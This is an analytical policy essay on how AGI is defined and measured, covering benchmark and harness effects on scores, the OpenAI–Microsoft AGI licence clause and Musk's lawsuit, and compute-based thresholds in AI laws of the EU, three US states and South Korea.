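Equal weights let strong abilities make up for missing ones. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90%, although few employers would keep a worker who could not retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the scores in ways that penalise weak areas more heavily. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because its score for memory storage is zero.

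Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. The score also does not measure danger. A model could score far below 100% because of poor audio processing and memory, yet still be able to break into a power company's network.

The paper's scores stop at GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every ability. He applied four definitions, including those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Hendrycks and colleagues, and concluded that no model then available was AGI. The weaknesses he listed included projects longer than a couple of days, simple web navigation and learning from experience over long periods.

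François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that a developer can achieve high performance on a known task with enough training data, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. His ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs, therefore use unfamiliar puzzles. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into small games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves.

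### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security test. The company also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. All three scores are OpenAI's own figures. The verdicts below apply each definition to the public evidence.

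| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's short definition of TAI | Too early to tell | Release began on 3 September 2026, and a change like the industrial revolution would take far longer to show. |
| Karnofsky's detailed definition of TAI | Not shown | In September 2026 OpenAI said Astra had helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. That is less than doing all of a scientist's work unaided. |
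| Narrowly transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Plausible | The 100% score on ExploitBench, from September 2026, suggests that wide use could permanently change computer security. |
| Transformative and radically transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Not shown | The September 2026 scores measure skills and say little about effects across society. |
| OpenAI Charter | Not shown | The 72.6% score on OSWorld 2.0, from September 2026, covers only work on a computer. |
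| DeepMind's levels | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI undecided | Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026, but nobody has agreed on a test of "most cognitive tasks". |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undecided | The October 2025 paper stops at GPT-5, with 57%. Astra's September 2026 scores do not cover all ten abilities. |
| Chollet's skill learning | Undecided | On 3 September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the test set-up. |

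Most of the open verdicts result from missing tests, so they do not show that Astra lacks the relevant abilities. A regulator applying one of these definitions would have to commission the tests itself or accept the scores the developer chose to publish.

### Two scores for one model

Even on an agreed benchmark, a model's score can depend on its harness. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports two ARC-AGI-3 results for the same model, each obtained with a different harness, which is the software that shows the model the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves.

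Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that includes an adapter for OpenAI's models. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. With the Standard harness, Astra lost much of its earlier reasoning and had to rely on its notes. The run with the adapter also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

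If a law had set its threshold at 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have met it with the adapter and missed it by a wide margin without the adapter, on the same day and with the same weights. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is probably the better guide for a law meant to prevent harm, because a customer or thief could build a good harness for far less than it costs to train a model. A threshold would need to name the harness or require developers to report the best result that anyone can reasonably get.

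Scores on this benchmark also rose quickly. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2, a newer OpenAI model, at 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. A 90% threshold that looked remote in spring would have covered three companies by late autumn. The jump also weakens part of Todd's list from early 2026, because models then did badly at tasks like exploring an unfamiliar game and learning its rules.

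### Claims that AGI had arrived

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that AGI had arrived. Both companies profit when people believe this, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. That financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the most striking evidence, did not agree that Astra was AGI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Greg Kamradt, also of ARC Prize, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had in effect reached human level on ARC-AGI-3. These statements are compatible because a system can match people at learning small games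 and still be worse at many other things.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, also disputed that Astra was AGI. His 2022 definition requires an intelligence to be flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. He proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. That paper leaves out physical skills such as cooking, so he has supported two definitions with different requirements. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much more demanding definition, which requires AGI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

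The published reliability figures also changed. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was first given as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. A regulator relying on the post would have needed to record when it read the page.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think that arguments over whether a model is AGI have little practical importance. In an essay written after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. The explosion made it clear that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb immediately affected the war. They think no particular level of ability marks AGI, and they expect that reaching any chosen level would change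 little at first.

Their economic argument is that AI capabilities have little effect until they are widely adopted. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt laws. For electricity and computers this took decades. Even during the industrial revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. Workers would also move to tasks that AI had not yet automated, so a system that outperformed people at most of today's paid work might not outperform them at most future paid work.

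Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A highly capable system may still have little control over the world, because people decide what it is allowed to access and do. How capable a system must be to become dangerous therefore depends on its environment. They argue that people care about AGI because of its effects, but a definition has to refer to properties of the system, which are only weakly linked to those effects. They conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of AGI should not affect policymakers' decisions.

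Todd argues that the human level is special because an AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that could do nearly everything people do would be more like a large increase in the number of workers. It could also do AI research. Progress might then speed up greatly, instead of being slow as it was with electricity. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can take over its own development, and whether factories, regulators and customers would slow the results down anyway.

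Lawmakers can also accept that AGI is not a milestone and still set a legal threshold. The law often sets fixed thresholds for things that change gradually. People mature gradually and at different rates, but many countries let them sign binding contracts from eighteen so that courts don't have to assess each person's maturity. These countries also set different ages for different activities, such as driving and voting. Legislators could likewise set one threshold for publishing a model's weights and another for letting it act without supervision.

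This reply answers the objection that nothing special happens at the line, but it does not show that AGI would be a good place to draw one. Age works as a legal test because a birth certificate easily settles it, nobody can change their age by choosing a different test, and maturity tends to increase with age. An AGI score is hard to establish and can rise by more than 37 percentage points with a new harness. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability predicts harm poorly, a line at AGI would also block harmless systems and allow dangerous ones. A narrower test, such as whether a system can break into well-defended computers, would fit the comparison with age better because it would measure something closer to the harm.

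### Who chooses the definition

More evidence about AI systems may not settle what AGI means. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the term does not refer to a single, stable thing. DeepMind measures performance against skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues measure a profile of mental abilities, and Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. Aguilera Briones argues that these are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. Without an agreed rule for choosing among them, companies, researchers and governments can each propose the threshold that suits their purposes.

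Aguilera Briones shows how much depends on the choice of definition by testing one claim against five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It succeeds only where AGI means better performance than people on a chosen set of tasks. It fails under DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's approach. The result is uncertain under economic definitions because he has no evidence that the systems can replace workers on the necessary scale. He did all the scoring himself and says others still need to repeat it. The evidence predates Astra, so a new test might give different results.

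Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions "political instruments". A definition based on economically valuable work, like OpenAI's, draws attention to what customers will pay for, while Google DeepMind's reference to most cognitive tasks draws attention to a broader range of abilities. Companies may be sincere in their definitions, but their choices still affect what outsiders measure and when investors or regulators can demand proof.

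Aguilera Briones argues that governments should check who wrote a definition of AGI, who gains from the decision on whether a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rule later. A developer that controlled this whole process could declare AGI early if the label attracted investors, or delay the declaration for years if the label brought a stricter legal status.

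## The OpenAI–Microsoft licence that was to end at AGI

OpenAI once had this kind of control over a commercial licence. Under its agreements with Microsoft from 2019, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached. These agreements are the clearest example of a written rule for taking an AI system out of a commercial licence. The two companies later changed who decided that AGI had arrived and what Microsoft would then lose. In April 2026 they stopped tying the payments to AGI, and OpenAI is not known to have formally declared AGI before then.

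### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to shift its focus to building a product. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to a company post quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). In September 2020, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later sued the company, writes in his *Complaint* (2024) that the licence covered only pre-AGI technology and that OpenAI's non-profit board decided when the company had reached AGI.

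The 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's case. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. When OpenAI announced the deal in 2019, it described AGI as a more capable system, one that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A system that slightly outperformed people at most paid work could meet the contract's definition and still fall well short of that description. The contract's definition also includes no test, so the board would have had to choose its own evidence.

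Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Ticong (2025) writes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. Ticong's version fits a licence for pre-AGI technology better, since an old model does not become AGI when its developer builds a new one. She adds that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to the newest models and been unable to build a replacement from the research it had paid for.

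On both accounts, Microsoft's licence would have excluded AGI, which would have stayed with OpenAI. The clause did not make AGI public property or forbid its sale. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which Musk attached to his complaint, dedicates the non-profit's property to charitable purposes. It also commits the non-profit to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", a qualifier that leaves OpenAI a good deal of choice.

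### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. The news site The Information described it in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (2024) gives the same figure but relies on The Information's report, so it does not independently confirm it.

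The test protected the investors by letting Microsoft keep its access until OpenAI's systems could earn the early investors everything they were due. It is a poor measure of ability. A narrow system that designed very profitable medicines might pass, while a system that could do every office job might fail because competitors had pushed prices down to cost.

The companies could also have disagreed about what "ability to generate" meant. If a forecast was enough evidence, OpenAI could have claimed AGI long before it earned the profits. If the companies had to wait for actual profits, a business making $10 billion a year would have needed ten years to reach $100 billion.

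The board apparently still decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could make that determination, according to Fortune (2025). In The Information's account, meeting the profit threshold was the only way to reach AGI, but Ticong treats it as a second way for Microsoft to lose access, separate from a declaration by the board. On Ticong's account, the board could therefore have declared AGI while the company was losing money.

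### An expert panel and fixed dates

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion if it did not finish the conversion by the end of the year, which put Microsoft in a strong position to ask for concessions.

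OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement does not name the panel's members, explain who would appoint them or list the evidence they would consider. It does set out what would happen to Microsoft's rights:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and would include post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails".
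- Rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Model weights and architecture did not count as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to those.
- Exclusivity would end at AGI. Until then, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud was the only one that could host OpenAI's API, the paid connection through which other companies use the models.
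- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.

Microsoft's licence would therefore no longer have excluded a model because of AGI. Microsoft could have kept selling post-AGI models until the end of 2032, and a declaration of AGI would mainly have affected money, research and exclusivity. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to stay under a limit on computing power, well above what the leading models of the time had used.

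Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and the panel could reject such a declaration. But nothing in the announced terms let the panel act if OpenAI made no declaration, however capable its models became.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The panel would still have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The statement did not repeat the definition, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the companies were using the 2019 wording, the $100 billion test or something else.

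### Payments that no longer depend on AGI

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a revenue share.

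The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Foley (2026) reads it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are very probably right, because exclusivity has ended and the payments now follow a calendar. But the announcement does not mention the research rights either, so the full contract may still refer to AGI. For the payments, at least, nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, because the companies need only the date and the amount paid so far.

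OpenAI had a commercial reason to give up the clause. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* argues that access to more computing power from companies like Amazon was worth more to OpenAI than AGI, however it was defined. Foley notes that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the deal. Without the clause, Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would stop its income early.

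Because of this change, Greg Brockman's claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived did not affect payments to Microsoft. His public remark was not a formal declaration, but under the October 2025 terms OpenAI could have followed it with one and sent the question to the panel.

### Who gains from a declaration

Under the licence, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI at Microsoft's expense. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had revenue of $60 billion a year and owed Microsoft a tenth of it. If the panel verified AGI one year earlier, OpenAI would keep $6 billion that would otherwise go to Microsoft. OpenAI would therefore want an early declaration, and Microsoft would pay lawyers and experts to dispute it. Fortune reports that people saw OpenAI's sole power to decide as leverage over Microsoft.

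Musk expected the opposite. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days while most of the board left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen the new members, and that the board would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI. He said that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's cloud and that Microsoft had so far paid only part of a promised $10 billion. Musk did not prove this, but he had identified a real weakness, which is that the people who make a decision may not share the interests of the company they make it for. The lack of any known declaration fits his theory, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that OpenAI's models did not meet the definition.

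The AI news site The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, shortly before he signed a deal that relied on the term. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said they would build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" then. Lawmakers cannot leave a legal threshold open in the way a company can with its own goals.

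A public law that made developers stop selling AGI or hand it to the state would give them a reason to deny having it. A developer could dispute the definition, avoid running decisive tests, or release a version just below the threshold. It would also face no opponent like Microsoft, with a large sum at stake and inside knowledge of the technology. Customers would not want to lose the service, and a rival that reported the developer might fall under the same rule a few months later. The challenge would most likely have to come from a public body with the power to demand evidence and decide for itself whether a system is AGI.

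A developer could also be subject to both a contract and a statute. OpenAI would then want to tell the panel that a model was AGI and the regulator that it was not, and the panel and the regulator could each use what OpenAI had told the other. In the example above, OpenAI would probably not declare AGI to save $6 billion if doing so put $60 billion of sales at risk. A strict statute could therefore stop companies from declaring AGI when they otherwise would have.

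### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk filed his complaint in a California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He mainly accused OpenAI of breaking a founding promise to develop AGI for humanity's benefit and not for private profit. He also asked the court to determine that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, a system OpenAI was reportedly developing, and on other next-generation models.

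As evidence that GPT-4 was AGI, he cited its scores on the American bar exam (90th percentile), a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants (99th percentile) and an exam for wine waiters (77%). He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who thought GPT-4 could be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

This was weak support for a finding under the contract. The researchers themselves called GPT-4 an "incomplete" AGI, and exam results do not show that a system outperforms people at most paid work. Musk's complaint used a looser definition of AGI, a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 also falls far short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' score, which covers ten abilities.

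If the licence left the decision to OpenAI's board, as Musk himself said, a court would first have needed a reason to overrule the board, such as a conflict of interest. Musk was also not a party to the licence. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called his suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". The technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed out that a trial would in effect ask jurors who probably knew little about the technology to define AGI.

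The case that went to trial was a separate one that Musk filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, according to the Daily Journal. A later complaint published by HackerNoon, apparently from the federal case, repeated the allegation that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and quoted the same Microsoft researchers. But at the trial in spring 2026, the jury considered two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds a separate question, whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The jurors could have answered all of these without deciding whether any model was AGI.

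The Information reported on the day of the closing arguments that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had reassured the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and had barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Their finding on timing also cleared Microsoft.

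No court is known to have ruled on what AGI means or whether GPT-4 qualified. PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal. An appeal would mostly concern the time limit. If he won, he would probably revive his claims about the charity, and a court could again decide those claims without defining AGI.

### Lessons for public law

In their later deals, the companies negotiated more over who would decide whether AGI had been reached, and what would follow, than over what AGI is. Under the early terms, one decision by OpenAI's board could have denied Microsoft all future models, so Microsoft had strong reason to contest both the decision and the clause. In October 2025 the companies made less depend on AGI, and in April 2026 they relied on dates and a payment cap, which are much easier to check than whether a system is AGI. Legislators could likewise attach most duties to facts that are easy to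 establish, and let only a few consequences depend on a disputed judgment about a system's abilities.

Unlike the original, a public version of the expert panel should be able to open a review without waiting for a developer's declaration, since developers would have reasons to stay silent. Its criteria would also have to be public, because developers cannot fairly be expected to comply with a threshold they haven't been shown. OpenAI and Microsoft could keep their definition private for almost seven years because it bound only them.

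The case does not show whether experts can apply a definition of AGI reliably, because no panel is known to have tried. It is also a poor guide to safety, because the clause divided money and technology between two companies, and a mistaken declaration would mostly have hurt one of them. A mistake under a public law could leave a dangerous system on sale or take a harmless one away from millions of people.

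OpenAI and Microsoft could also abandon their rule whenever both wanted to, and they did so six months after creating the panel. A statute would bind every developer it covered, including those that had opposed it. A company could lobby for an amendment, but it could not get an exemption by offering shares or a larger cloud contract. Lawmakers would also find a bad definition harder to replace than two companies would, and regulators and courts would have to apply it until then.

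## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have each set a legal threshold for training compute above which developers of very large AI models have extra duties. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is much easier to establish than whether a model is AGI, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. None of these laws requires developers to stop selling a model when it exceeds the threshold.

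### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The AI Act's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" with such numbers. The thresholds are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

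The total number of operations used to train a model is easy to confuse with a computer's speed. A slow computer can train a very large model if it runs for long enough. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold in operations "per second", although the threshold applies to the total used in training. The American export controls of the 1990s did use operations per second, because they applied to computers.

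Developers and outsiders estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N is the number used per token.

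A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and well below California's of 10^26. The same model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 145 days to reach 10^26.

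The formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is adjusted to make successful behavior more likely. The three American statutes also count this later compute, so an outsider who knows only N and D will underestimate the total.

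### The five laws

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider may contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk.

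The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. The EU therefore treats compute as evidence, and officials can designate a model below the threshold or decline to designate one above it.

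The American statutes leave less room for judgment. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. To be a "large frontier developer", a company must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrites the state's RAISE Act, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, as does Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). No official in these states can designate a model below the compute threshold as a frontier model or exempt one above it.

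The 10^26 figure predates the state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the order's reporting rules then applied to systems "more advanced than any that exist today".

South Korea's threshold is also 10^26, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). To qualify, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose risks that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

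| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | What follows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the provider may rebut; the Commission may designate other models | None | The provider evaluates the model, assesses and reduces systemic risks, and reports serious incidents | European Commission; Schuett and colleagues |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones also publish and follow a safety framework | AGORA |
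| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers also file a disclosure statement | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | As in New York. Large developers also need a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
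| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus cutting-edge technology and significant risk | None among the three conditions | The operator may have to plan for risks, protect users and report to the government | Cooley; DLA Piper |

Under the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little could train a model above 10^26 and escape the fuller duties. Such a firm may deserve more attention than a rich one, since Shavell's argument suggests that having less to lose may give it weaker reasons to be careful. New York's original Act would have covered more of these firms. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it defined a "large" developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment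 replaced this definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

It is unclear how many models the Korean law covers. When it took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met its conditions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that a handful of models exceed 10^26. If both are right, either the Korean law's other two conditions excluded those models or they exceeded 10^26 after it took effect.

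### Duties that leave the model on sale

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release. The developer needs no approval from the state, even if its own assessment finds a serious risk. But a large developer must also comply with the safety framework it has published. If that framework says the company will not release a model with certain abilities, releasing one breaks the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. This self-imposed limit is the closest SB 53 comes to a ban, and the developer may revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

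New York and Illinois come closer to requiring a permit. In both states, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and contacts for officials. It does not have to describe what the model can do, although the agency may ask for more information. A company that never filed would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the running costs. The yearly penalty is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer.

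The filing could still matter for a later change of legal status. A developer must renew it whenever the model changes owners, so both states will have a record of who owns the largest models. A government would need such a record before it could control transfers of weights.

South Korea's minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea’s Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

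### Why compute is a poor measure of ability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then need:

- 3.3 × 10^25 after one year
- 1.1 × 10^25 after two years
- 3.7 × 10^24 after three years

The model would fall below the American threshold within a year and the European one within three, though it would be no less dangerous. Companies are also training larger models, so more of them are crossing the thresholds. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the 2030 models would be some way behind that year's best, so a fixed threshold would cover many ordinary models while missing efficient ones.

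In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model acquires similar abilities for much less compute. In the American statutes, the large model's training does not clearly count towards the small one's total. A company that distilled a rival's model might therefore never qualify as a frontier developer. New York's original Act covered distilled models whose compute cost over $5 million, but the amended text has no such clause. In the EU, a smaller version of a general-purpose model remains a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, and the Commission could designate it if its capabilities were equivalent.

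A developer can also get more ability from the same compute by using it at a different stage of training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that extra training after pre-training improved a smaller model more than a larger pre-training run would have. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, so a threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. OpenAI has not published either figure, so Epoch's comparison is an estimate, and a regulator without access to the company's records would also have to rely on estimates.

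The American definitions leave another gap when one company builds on another's weights. If a start-up downloads a model that took 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^24 of its own, the new version seems to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But under the California and New York texts, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The start-up's own 10^24 operations fall short, so it probably owes no report on the version it releases.

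None of the laws' thresholds counts compute used to run a model after training. Many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and customers can run thousands of copies at once. Running the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If it produced 10 trillion tokens in a year, it would use 8 × 10^24 operations, close to the EU's training threshold. A better harness can also raise performance without further training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

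Narrow systems may fall outside these laws whatever their size. The American statutes cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model built solely to design viruses would not be covered. California's legislature recognised part of the problem in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed". Legislators had narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

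### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all these failures and still defend the measure as an easy way to choose which models to examine. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical progress. A fixed compute threshold covers both too much and too little, and it is not flexible. But it is far more precise than any definition of AGI. Developers can also apply it in minutes with figures they already have, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists and time.

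Developers also know early how much compute they will use. Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the AI Act's recitals, training takes considerable planning, so a provider should know before training ends that its model will exceed the threshold. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. Some harms can occur while a developer is still testing, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so a regulator that waited for test results might act too late.

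This defence requires closer examination of any model above the compute threshold. The AI Act requires evaluations of these models and lets a provider argue that its model is harmless. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them. If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, its developer spends some time and money on tests and reports. Missing a dangerous model would be much worse, so a low compute threshold is reasonable.

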